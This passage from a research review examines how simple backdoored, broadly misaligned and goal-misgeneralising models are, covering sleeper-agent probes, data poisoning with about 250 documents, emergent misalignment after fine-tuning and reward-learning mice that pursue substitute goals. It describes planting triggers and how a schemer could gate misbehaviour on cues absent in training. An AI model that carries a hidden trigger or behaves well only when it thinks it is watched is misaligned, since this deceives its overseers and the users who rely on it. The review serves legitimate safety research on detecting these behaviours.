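The closest work to measuring a hidden trigger's cost is a forum post, *Interpreting Complexity*, which estimates the LLC one input at a time. It runs the usual SGLD procedure but records how much the loss rises on each input separately. Inputs whose loss rises a lot depend on precisely set weights. In an image classifier trained with 10% of its labels deliberately wrong, the mislabelled images had much higher LLC estimates than the others.

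The post then describes a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories mixed with a few trigger phrases, each followed by an unusual ending. The four memorised trigger texts it lists scored between 270 and 364, while the seven ordinary stories scored between 170 and 217. The loss at the trained weights did not separate the two groups.

This is suggestive, but the sample is tiny, and the post acknowledges that simpler methods can also detect these texts because they look so odd (one ends in a long string of 0s and 1s). The model memorised specific passages, whereas a sleeper agent has to apply a rule to coding questions it has never seen. The post leaves sleeper agents to future work.

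A whole-model estimate would have trouble detecting a rare trigger. Suppose one example in 100,000 contains the trigger, and moving some weight by w raises the loss on those examples by w². The average loss then rises by only 0.00001w². This direction's true contribution is 1/2, but with a localisation strength of 1 and the standard temperature, it adds only 0.01 to the estimate at 10,000 examples and 0.30 at a million. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) makes a similar point about rare pairs of words, which contribute more to the estimate as the inverse temperature rises.

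### Reading the trigger from the activations

The readout side has much better data. In April 2024 Anthropic published a follow-up on its sleeper agents, which used the following procedure:

1. Give the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with the answer "no".
2. Record the activations in a middle layer at the end of each text, and subtract one set from the other. The result is a direction in activation space.
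3. Measure how far the activations for any new prompt point in that direction.

The two texts contained no trigger and no code, yet the direction predicted with an AUROC of 99.3% whether a prompt would lead the model to write insecure code. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50% is guessing.) The prompts did not include the model's answers, so the probe could not be reacting to the insecure code. Similar questions gave AUROCs above 99%, and the method worked across several base models, types of bad behaviour and ways of planting the backdoor. It found nothing on Claude 2 without the backdoor training.

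Measured by readout complexity, the decision to misbehave was about as simple as a property can be. But the question about helpfulness may have contributed little to this result. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, and factual questions with one true and one false answer gave scores of up to 98.7%. Anthropic explains this by showing that the difference between triggered and normal coding questions dominated the activations in the middle layers. At about 45% of the network's depth, it was the largest single source of variation among coding questions.

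The same layers barely distinguished 2023 from 2024 on other kinds of question, which the model answers normally in both years. So the direction tracked the combination of the year and a coding task. In the early layers, the distinction between years wasn't prominent for either kind of question. Khilar cites a study in which a model had fully represented a trigger by 7.5% to 25% of the way through its layers. If both results hold for the same models, a network would detect the cue in its early layers and select a response in later ones, and the second step is the one that resembles what a schemer does.

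Anthropic warns that this direction may be prominent only because of how the company planted the backdoor, and that the results reveal little about deceptive models that arise naturally. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) suggests that simple probes may work on sleeper agents because those models are too simplistic. A contributor to a 2024 forum thread on *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reports a finding that such probes don't generalise to unintended deception.

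A later test gave much weaker results. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, planted several backdoors in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Some made the model refuse harmless requests, and others made it give unsafe medical advice to users in certain countries. Two versions of the probe scored between 0.40 and 0.74, where random guessing scores 0.5. The test was harder because Mahmoud and colleagues applied their probes unchanged to other backdoors, while Anthropic built and tested each probe on the same model.

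Sparse autoencoders worked better. In Qwen3 8B, five features were among the ten that changed most under at least two of the three backdoors studied. Suppressing one of these five cut the success of a backdoor not used in the search by 96%, and suppressing another eliminated the refusal backdoor. The best single feature for each model detected triggered prompts with scores from 0.70 to 0.87. Transfer was weaker for a backdoor inserted by editing the weights directly.

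The dictionary for that model has about 65,000 features, so naming one takes 16 bits and naming all five takes 80. These figures measure how few bits a new backdoor needs to point to something the model already represents. They don't include what it takes to recognise the trigger. The five features recur across different triggers, so they probably represent a general change of behaviour rather than any one trigger. The count also depends on the researchers' choice to keep ten features per backdoor.

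Newer probes may do better at detecting deception that isn't tied to a planted cue. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that its probes for sabotage and deception outperformed every monitor that read only the model's actions, and generalised to very different situations. However, the probes can only be as accurate as the model's own belief about what it is doing, and false alarms may be a problem in practice.

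### Why 250 documents is not a measure of complexity

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to plant a backdoor, so that the model would produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Larger models received more clean text, up to 260 billion tokens.

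The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed to backdoor Llama 3.1 8B.

This is consistent with a trigger having a fixed, small complexity. In a two-part code, including a rule that takes C bits to describe shortens the total description once the rule saves more than C bits on the data. If the rule saves s bits on each poisoned document, this happens after C/s documents, however much clean text surrounds them. We would expect a constant count if neither C nor s changes with the size of the model.

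But the count alone doesn't give C, because the same behaviour can need different amounts of data. In another experiment, the model needed more poisoned examples when each training batch contained more of them. Souly and colleagues suspect this is because the model needs a certain number of separate updates. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) describes simple models in which a trigger ten times stronger makes up for having 100 times fewer poisoned examples. The number of documents therefore also depends on the training schedule and the strength of the trigger.

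The three counts are also so far apart that one model's threshold could be 110 documents and another's 240, and both would fit the results. All the backdoors were simple, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour would need more data. That is the most important question for using these counts to measure complexity.

### The same cost in a larger network

If a trigger takes 100,000 bits to encode whatever the size of the network, then at 16 bits per parameter it uses about 0.001% of a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00005% of one with 13 billion. If training favours simplicity because parameters are scarce, as Carlsmith thinks most plausible, training should select less strongly against the trigger in a larger network.

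The volume argument leads to a different conclusion. A solution that needs C more bits than another occupies 2^(−C) times as much parameter space, whatever the network's size. A backdoor's lower loss on poisoned data can outweigh this factor, but a schemer has no such advantage over an aligned model with the same training loss. Scale would help the schemer only if it reduced C, for example because the larger model already recognises tests for other reasons.

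Most of the evidence on model size concerns whether backdoors last and how easy they are to detect. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived safety training best in the largest models. Khilar cites work in which the AUROC for detecting poisoned adapters from their weights fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. The drop may occur because a trigger of fixed size is harder to find among more weights, although larger models also differ in other ways.

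Activations don't show the same decline. Mahmoud and colleagues' best feature scored 0.82, 0.78 and 0.80 for Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the probes in *Telling FIBS* worked better on more capable models.

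## Narrow against general misbehaviour in fine-tuned language models

A backdoored model misbehaves under one condition because somebody wrote that condition into its training data. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also make a model misbehave broadly, which Betley and colleagues called *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes, and it began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. A narrower rule, "write insecure code but otherwise behave normally", would also have fitted the training data.

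*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) compares a conditional and an unconditional bad policy trained into the same language model. It is the most direct comparison of the two so far.

### Training a model to give only bad medical advice

For their first results, posted in 2025, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned a 48-layer chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and also gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

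Mixing good advice on other topics into the training data didn't produce a narrowly misaligned model. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice, and with smaller shares it learned neither the narrow nor the general behaviour well. General misalignment fell to 0% only when the bad advice was diluted 1:12, and the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

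A penalty during training kept the misbehaviour narrow. The researchers wrote parallel questions on other topics, such as finance, with good and bad answers, and penalised the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original on this material. The model could therefore change its medical answers but not the others. It gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

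The penalty had to be strong. With a weaker one, some models scored 0% on the general questions but became broadly misaligned when Soligo and colleagues scaled up the fine-tuned parameters. These models had learned the general behaviour too weakly for it to show. Scaling didn't have this effect on the models trained with a stronger penalty, which were the ones used in the comparisons.

### Norm, noise and reversion

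They trained a narrow and a general version of three kinds of change, all at layer 24: a *steering vector* (a fixed list of numbers added to the layer's activations), a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter. Adapter rank can't distinguish the narrow rule from the general one here, since even a steering vector can encode either.

The comparisons were:

- **Loss at a given norm.** The *norm* is the overall size of the change to the model. Soligo and colleagues scaled each solution up and down and recorded its loss on the bad medical advice. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, and even then their loss was higher than that of the general solutions.
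- **Loss under noise.** They replaced each solution x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is random noise at right angles to x. At every noise level ε, the loss of the narrow solutions rose more, for all three kinds of change.
- **Reversion.** They took models that had learned the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training. Both the steering vectors and the adapters went back to the general solution.

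The first two tests can be read as rough measures of description length. Under a code that gives smaller changes shorter descriptions, a solution with a larger norm takes more bits to describe, and so does one that tolerates less noise. However, if y has the same length as x, which keeps the norm constant, larger solutions receive more noise in absolute terms. The narrow solutions' fragility may therefore be partly due to their size.

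### Is the general rule simpler?

All three results point towards the general rule, but they don't show that it is simpler in the sense that matters for the argument about deception. That argument compares an aligned model and a schemer with the same training loss. In these experiments the general rule also fits the data better, which could lead training to favour it even if the two rules are equally complex.

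The training objective may explain some of the difference in loss, because the narrow models had to satisfy a second requirement, which usually makes a model fit the original data less well. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, found that a KL penalty greatly reduced emergent misalignment but substantially impeded learning when the task required a large departure from the original model. The penalty didn't seem to impede learning on a more realistic task.

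The reversion test partly answers this objection, because training still moves away from the narrow solution after the penalty is removed. There is also some evidence that ordinary training doesn't find narrow solutions by luck. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with many different learning-rate schedules. They looked for pairs of runs in which the run with lower training loss was also better aligned on other questions. On their larger question sets, the biggest alignment gap in such pairs was only 2 to 5 points out of 100.

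A second explanation is that the narrow rule needs a gate, "if the question is medical", and an imperfect gate raises the loss by itself. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a general model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9 on each of 100 medical questions. Its total loss is 15.2 bits. A narrow model does slightly better on 99 of them, with a probability of 0.92, but it misclassifies a question about jaw pain as dental and gives the bad answer a probability of 0.001. Its total loss is 21.9 bits, about 10 of them from that one mistake. The researchers offered this kind of explanation as a hypothesis. If it is right, simplicity and performance are hard to separate, because a rule with fewer parts also has fewer ways to fail.

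### What pretraining has already supplied

The general rule may also add little complexity because the model already has a broad concept of bad behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) looked for such a concept in a 14-billion-parameter chat model before any harmful fine-tuning. The study ran the model on identical answers, preceded by a prompt that described the speaker as either reckless or careful. The difference in activations gave a small set of directions, which were largely shared across four unrelated topics.

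Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But removing them during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice. Nadaf warns that this isn't an independent finding, because the same alignment score measured both behaviours.

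In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find that harmful fine-tuning strengthens features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. They traced the features that control misalignment to web documents about villains and domination. For a model trained on such documents, "behave like a villain" can be a short pointer to something it already represents, while "give bad advice, but only about medicine" needs that pointer and a condition. The general rule would then be simpler, but only relative to what this model learned in pretraining.

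The general rule is not necessarily simple as measured by the LLC. Nadaf measured how the loss changes along weight directions taken from three broadly misaligned models. Unusually flat loss along these directions would lower the coefficient, but the loss rose with the 2.001th power of distance, compared with the 2.002th power along random directions, so both behaved like directions in a regular model. The misalignment directions also had about seven times the total curvature of the random ones. A small step along them therefore changes the model's behaviour a lot, which could help explain why the general solution needs such a small norm. But a steeply curved direction leaves less volume, so a measure based on volume would count it as more complex.

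### How general the general solution is

The general model misbehaves more on some prompts than on others. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the harmful training data. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average rank correlation across 12 combinations of model and dataset was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models. A model told to act evil in its system prompt showed no consistent pattern.

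Li and colleagues also dispute the idea that all broadly misaligned models share one direction of misbehaviour. In one model, the directions learned from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but those learned from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.48% to 15.28%. Nadaf found a shared direction in three fine-tuned models, but all three had learned from bad advice, where Li and colleagues would expect one. So "general" in the original comparison may be closer to "bad on anything that resembles a request for advice", and the two rules may differ mainly in how abruptly they stop applying.

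Researchers also disagree about the measurements. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, re-scored the same outputs with different judge models and thresholds and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. Fine-tuning on harmless but odd data, such as unpopular tastes in art, gave rates of about 5%. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, found that the standard judge counts some answers, such as replies written as database queries, as misaligned only because they imitate the style of the training data. In the comments, Jan Betley replied that a single question far from the training data is enough to show that emergent misalignment exists, but agreed that comparing rates is a problem.

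These errors are too small to explain the gap between 40% and 0%. The 0% is more doubtful, because a narrow model that scores 0% on a few general questions could have changed in ways those questions miss. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 13 harmful datasets and scored eight kinds of misbehaviour separately. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced a misbehaviour rate of 0.00 on the eight questions that most studies use, but the discrimination rate rose 18% of the way from its original value to the maximum.

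Emergent misalignment also doesn't happen every time. Domingues and colleagues' overall measure ranged from 0.565 for one model to 0.001 for another, whose unusual architecture may have made it hard to change. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found emergent misalignment consistently in only two of 12 open models trained on insecure code, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues, however, saw no clear relationship with model size.

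Schreiber and Goldstein's results on timing are harder to explain by a simple preference for the general rule. In the runs that became broadly misaligned, the model had learned on average 93% of the coding task before the misalignment appeared. Either the narrow behaviour comes first, or the general change is there from the start but too weak to show, as it was under Soligo and colleagues' weaker penalty. Nadaf found that the first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers on unrelated questions, but a step on harmless chat data did so slightly more, so this doesn't show which explanation is right.

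Differences between datasets can make a model's behaviour look more stable than it is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately trained a model on bad and good financial advice. The misaligned model seemed to recover after about 40 good examples and then to resist further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again. Soligo and colleagues made their parallel questions as similar in structure as possible, but the reversion test would be more convincing if other researchers repeated it with different datasets.

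### When a condition costs almost nothing

Models can learn to largely confine misbehaviour to a particular condition without being forced to, which suggests that conditions don't always add much complexity. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained models only on bad medical advice, with no good examples or penalty to discourage them from misbehaving everywhere. Every training question ended with an instruction to answer between a pair of tags, and the trained models misbehaved almost only when that instruction was present.

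Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found something similar when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Their models seemed fine on standard questions but misbehaved when a system prompt asked for the answer as Python code.

| Model | Training data | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Bad medical advice, all with tags | 0.0% | 22.8% |
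| Llama 3.1 8B | Bad medical advice, all with tags | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Bad medical advice, all with tags | 1.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 90% insecure code, 10% helpful chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% insecure code, 10% helpful chat | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

In the last two rows, a tenth of the data was enough to confine the misbehaviour, whereas Soligo and colleagues' model became broadly misaligned even when five sixths of its data was good advice. A likely reason is that code looks very different from conversation, while a medical question looks much like a financial one. Saxena's tags are an even clearer cue, and because they also appear in the answers, the model may be able to identify the condition from its own first few words. Saxena's results were less clear-cut for financial advice, where one model gave misaligned answers 16.25% of the time without the cue and 40%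 with it.

The complexity a condition adds seems to depend on how easily the model can detect when it applies. Paraphrasing the instruction about tags reduced misalignment in one model from 21.8% to 10% or 11% but did not eliminate it, so the condition did not require the exact wording.

### What this implies for schemers

In Soligo and colleagues' study, a model with the general solution misbehaves openly, while one with the narrow solution needs a condition that determines when it misbehaves. A schemer resembles the narrow solution because it also needs a condition, which an aligned model doesn't. If conditions add complexity, that is a reason to think training is less likely to produce a schemer.

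But a gate may be less of a disadvantage for a schemer than it was for the narrow medical model. The medical data rewarded bad answers and the penalty punished them on neighbouring topics, so that model's gate had to be accurate. Training pushes a schemer only towards good behaviour, and if it defaults to behaving well whenever it is unsure, mistakes about its situation needn't raise its training loss. It still needs parameters and precision for the gate, but Saxena's results suggest that it can need little of either when the cue is clear.

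Saxena's experiment also suggests that a model's good behaviour could become conditional without any plan to deceive. If bad behaviour can come to depend on a cue that was present throughout training, good behaviour might too, and the model could then behave worse outside training, where the cue may be absent.

None of these experiments tests deceptive motives, because the training data rewarded the misbehaviour, as it does with a planted backdoor. The preference for broad rules could help developers, since a model trained to behave well in a limited set of situations may learn to behave well in general more easily than it learns to behave well only in those situations.

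## An intended goal against a simpler substitute in reinforcement learning

The fine-tuned models learned to misbehave from examples of misbehaviour, but a network can also learn the wrong goal from an entirely correct reward signal if a substitute goal earns much the same reward in training. Carlsmith's coin-collecting model is a hypothetical example. Researchers have produced real examples in simple video games, and one group has measured the complexity of the competing policies.

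### Goal misgeneralisation

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent in a new environment keeps its skills but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never formally define how low the reward must be.

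The same thing happened in other games. An agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. Another agent was rewarded only for opening chests and trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

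Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn substitute goals because those goals are easier to learn. A substitute may depend on simpler features, or it may provide feedback more often, as collecting keys does. But the researchers didn't measure the simplicity of any goal, and without a measure it is hard to predict which goal an agent will learn. In one maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Calling colour simpler than shape because of this result would be an example of Carlsmith's "trivial simplicity".

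It can also be unclear which goal to measure. The CoinRun agent had an *actor*, which chose its moves, and a *critic*, which estimated how much reward to expect. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times the agent reached it. Apparently, the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall.

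A few training levels in which the intended goal and the substitute differ can be enough to prevent the problem. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, found that the share needed varies between tasks. Their simulated mouse kept heading for the corner of a maze until about 10% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. When the substitute goal was to reach a dish that usually held the cheese, it was enough to move the cheese off the dish in 1% of levels. These thresholds resemble those Lovering and colleagues measured when they fine-tuned language models.

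Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved that if such levels are rare enough, a policy that pursues the substitute goal can come within any fixed tolerance of the highest possible reward. Their theorem doesn't model the biases of training, so it shows that training could produce this policy but not that it will.

### From loss to regret

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend the local learning coefficient to reinforcement learning. They replace the loss with the *regret*,

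G(w) = R_max − R(w),

where R(w) is the average reward of the policy with parameters w, and R_max is the average reward of the best policy. The rest of the LLC's definition stays the same.

A Bayesian learner also needs data and a way to score parameters against it. Here each data point is a *trajectory*, the record of one episode of play. If its reward falls short of the best average reward from the same starting position by g, that corresponds to a likelihood of e^(−g).

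An agent's policy affects which trajectories it sees, so to evaluate one policy using trajectories from another, Elliott and colleagues weight each trajectory by how much more or less likely the first policy is to produce it than the second. The calculation requires only the two policies' action probabilities, because the environment's probabilities cancel.

The free energy formula provably still holds with regret in place of loss, as long as no trajectory can earn more than the best average reward from its starting position. A game without chance meets this condition if the network can play it perfectly. In a game of chance, a lucky episode can beat the best average, so the proof may not apply.

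### The mouse and the cheese

Elliott and colleagues tested the theory on a simplified version of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' corner task. A mouse moves up, down, left or right on an open board of 11 by 11 squares and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese. Each extra step multiplies the reward by a discount factor, which was 0.98 in the main experiment. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about 40% of episodes and at a random position in the rest. There are only 14,520 possible combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly.

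The policy network, which had 15 convolutional layers, usually passed through three stages. It stayed at each for a long time and then changed quickly. The table gives LLC estimates averaged over 25 training runs.

| Policy | What the mouse does | LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| Corner-seeking | Takes a shortest path to the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
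| Cheese-seeking | Takes a shortest path to the cheese, wherever it is | 328.7 | 85.2 |

At each change of policy, the regret dropped sharply and the LLC rose sharply, as the theory predicts for a learner that starts with simple policies and moves to more complex ones as evidence for them accumulates. With a discount factor of 0.99 and randomly placed cheese in at least 60% of episodes, the network went from drifting to seeking the cheese without the intermediate stage.

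The LLC isn't a linear function of regret. In the 23 runs that showed all three stages, Elliott and colleagues found that the change in LLC per unit of regret differed between the two transitions by more than chance would explain (p = 0.0001). The overall size of the weights rose throughout training but showed no steps.

### When the more complex policy wins

With regret in place of loss, a policy's free energy after n trajectories is approximately nG + λ log n, and lower is better. Let δG be the extra regret of the corner-seeking policy and δλ the extra complexity of the cheese-seeking one. The free energy of the corner-seeking policy minus that of the cheese-seeking policy is then

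n δG − δλ log n.

While n is small, the second term can dominate, and the learner prefers to seek the corner even though this earns less reward. The preference reverses at the *critical* number of trajectories n*, where the difference is zero:

n*/log n* = δλ/δG.

The estimates in the table give δλ = 328.7 − 126.2 = 202.5. If, for illustration, the corner-seeking policy earns 0.01 less per episode, then n*/log n* is 20,250 and n* is about 250,000.

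The free energy formula leaves out terms that may matter here too. The calculation also requires the corner-seeking policy to meet a technical condition, which Elliott and colleagues say researchers would have to verify because that policy isn't optimal. The value of n* also depends on the scale of the reward. If the cheese were worth 10 instead of 1, the regret gap would be ten times as large and n* would fall to about 20,000, although the game would be the same. A reward has no natural scale, unlike the loss of a language model, which is a log probability.

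The value of 202.5 is uncertain because the estimator again counts weakly curved directions only partially. With the paper's localisation strength of 200 and nβ of 1,000, a direction where regret rises as 0.1w² adds 0.25 to the estimate instead of 0.5.

We can also calculate the actual regret gap from the rules of the game. The corner-seeking mouse never moves right or down, so it misses about 71% of randomly placed cheese. With a discount factor of 0.98, its regret averages 0.62 per random episode. Random episodes make up 60% of the total, so the gap is about 0.37. The formula then gives n* ≈ 4,600, less than half the 9,600 trajectories used in a single update. But in the run that Elliott and colleagues describe in detail, the network was still seeking the corner after about 2,000 updates, or 19 million trajectories.

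The formula therefore predicts the order of the stages, but its timing is far off, at least if n is the number of trajectories seen. Elliott and colleagues claim only qualitative predictions for SGD.

The timing of the first transition, from drifting to seeking the corner, also only partly fits the theory. Elliott and colleagues fitted a simple equation to this timing across training settings, with errors of at most 9.1%. Raising the discount factor from 0.97 to 0.98 delayed the transition by about 250 updates, which makes sense because wasted steps then reduce the discounted reward less. But raising the share of random episodes from 40% to 70% also delayed it, by about 200 updates, although they argue that more randomly placed cheese gives the network a stronger incentive to stop drifting.

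If the formula roughly describes the trade-off, it might help explain the thresholds that Abdel Sadek and colleagues found. A policy with a substitute goal loses reward only on levels that distinguish the two goals, so δG is proportional to the share of such levels. For a fixed amount of training, the share needed to produce the intended goal would then be proportional to δλ. The corner task needed about ten times as many of these levels as the dish task, so its δλ might be about ten times as large, other things equal. Measuring the LLC in both tasks would test this.

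### What the difference in LLC includes

A designer would call the corner-seeking policy misaligned, since the mouse was supposed to find the cheese. It is also simpler than the intended policy by this measure, as Langosco and colleagues' explanation would predict. But it isn't deceptive, because it earns less reward than the intended policy during training. Its designers could notice the problem from the reward alone, whereas a schemer would have no such shortfall. Elliott and colleagues also estimated the LLC on corner levels only, where both policies earn full reward, but these estimates varied much more within and between runs.

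The two policies also differ in the skills they require. The corner-seeking mouse needs only two of the four moves, while the cheese-seeking mouse needs all four and has to compare its own position with that of the cheese. Some of the 202.5 gap must come from this extra skill. In a maze, where reaching either target can take moves in every direction, the gap would come closer to measuring the difference between the goals.

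In every run, the LLC estimate fell gradually during the cheese-seeking stage while the policy barely changed, so the LLC does not depend only on what the policy does. Elliott and colleagues think SGD was finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. The cheese-seeking goal therefore has no single LLC, even in one network, and a comparison of two goals could depend on when researchers measure each one.

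### Other ways to put a number on a goal

Some measures depend only on behaviour. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Sims, 2026) defines a policy's complexity as the mutual information between the agent's situation and its action, or how much knowing the situation helps an observer predict the action. Wu and Sims penalised this quantity by different amounts in two small gridworlds and found that more complex policies earned more reward.

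By this measure, the drifting mouse has a complexity of zero, since it behaves the same way everywhere. The corner-seeking mouse uses two moves, so its complexity is at most 1 bit, and the cheese-seeking mouse uses four, so its complexity is at most 2 bits. Unlike the LLC, which fell while the policy stayed the same, these numbers wouldn't fall unless the policy changed. But they describe how much the mouse's moves depend on its situation, not how the network represents a goal.

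Other researchers measure how well a goal explains an agent's behaviour. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) give the example of a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. They model the mouse as seeking cheese with some level of competence, choose the level that best fits its behaviour, and calculate how much better than random guessing the model predicts its moves. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats. One that always goes towards it scores 0.69, as does one that always avoids it, because its behaviour is just as predictable.

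This score can't distinguish an intended goal from a substitute that leads to the same moves in training. If the cheese is always in the corner during training, "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" predict the mouse's path equally well. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on the situations where researchers observe the agent, and suggest that changing those situations might help distinguish true goals from spurious ones.

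Langosco and colleagues calculated something closer to a description length. They compared how probable an agent's path was if the agent was trying to reach some square with how probable it was if the agent was following a fixed policy with no goal. The table gives the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so a lower number means that hypothesis explains the path better.

| Agent's behaviour | Trying to reach a square | Following a fixed policy |
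|---|---|---|
| Reaches the target wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 |
| Goes to where the target was in training | 14.1 | 30 |
| Gets stuck when it starts somewhere new | 72 | 69 |

This distinguishes an agent with the wrong goal from one that has lost its skills. It isn't designed to rank the goals by simplicity, and every candidate goal has the same form, which is to reach one particular square.

A measure could also penalise complex goals. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) compare their approach with a proposal by the researcher Vanessa Kosoy, which subtracts the complexity of the utility function a policy serves from the complexity of the policy. A policy scores highly if it is complex but serves a simple goal. This would require calculating the complexity of each goal, but Xu and Rivera note that the most rigorous definitions of goal-directedness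 are difficult to compute in realistic settings. Their own method draws reward functions at random without favouring simple ones.

Researchers have also looked for the parts of a network that represent its goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) identified 11 channels, or groups of activations, that track the position of the cheese in a maze. Editing one of them could steer the mouse to other squares with an average path probability of 0.647, and editing all 11 raised this only to 0.695. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so the network must have other cheese-tracking parts that the search missed. Counting the 11 channels would therefore underestimate the complexity of even this simple goal.

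## How far the measures agree with one another

The mouse's substitute goal was simpler than the intended one, as measured by the LLC. Elliott and colleagues did not compress their networks or estimate their local volumes, so nobody knows whether compression or local volume would give the same ranking.

The table below shows which side of each comparison came out as more complex under each measure in the studies discussed so far. An empty cell means that none of these studies applied that measure to that comparison, though others may have.

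| Comparison | Probe description length | LLC | Compressibility | Local volume | Feature count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early or late in training (Pythia) | | Late (Urdshals and colleagues) | Late (Urdshals and colleagues) | Late (Scherlis and Belrose) | |
| Before or after grokking | | Before (Bereska and colleagues) | Before (DeMoss and colleagues) | After (Fan and colleagues) | Before (Bereska and colleagues) |
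| Well or badly generalising | | Badly (Lau and colleagues) | Badly (Yang and colleagues) | Badly (Scherlis and Belrose); well (Fan and colleagues) | |
| Clean or backdoored | | | | | |
| General or narrow misbehaviour | | | Narrow, by tolerance of noise (Soligo and colleagues) | | |
| Substitute or intended goal | | Intended (Elliott and colleagues) | | | |
| Spurious or intended feature | Depends on the pair (Lovering and colleagues; Cruz and colleagues) | | | | |

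Only 13 of the table's 35 cells have an entry, and just three of those are in the last four rows, which matter most for arguments about deception. The nearest results for backdoors don't fit the table, because Cinà and colleagues measured the size of the weights in simple classifiers and *Interpreting Complexity* compared different inputs to a single model.

Some cells are empty because the measure doesn't directly apply. For example, a probe needs a labelled property, and "late in training" isn't one. Researchers could fill other cells with only more computing time, by quantising the mouse's networks or estimating LLCs for the narrow and general adapters. The computing time isn't trivial, since one LLC estimate for the largest Pythia model that Urdshals and colleagues studied took about 3.5 hours on a high-end GPU.

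Agreement in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because many quantities rise or fall together during training. The match in that row is also loose. Scherlis and Belrose found that local volume in the 31-million-parameter Pythia model shrank smoothly after a steep early drop, but the LLC estimates for Pythia models of about that size did not rise smoothly.

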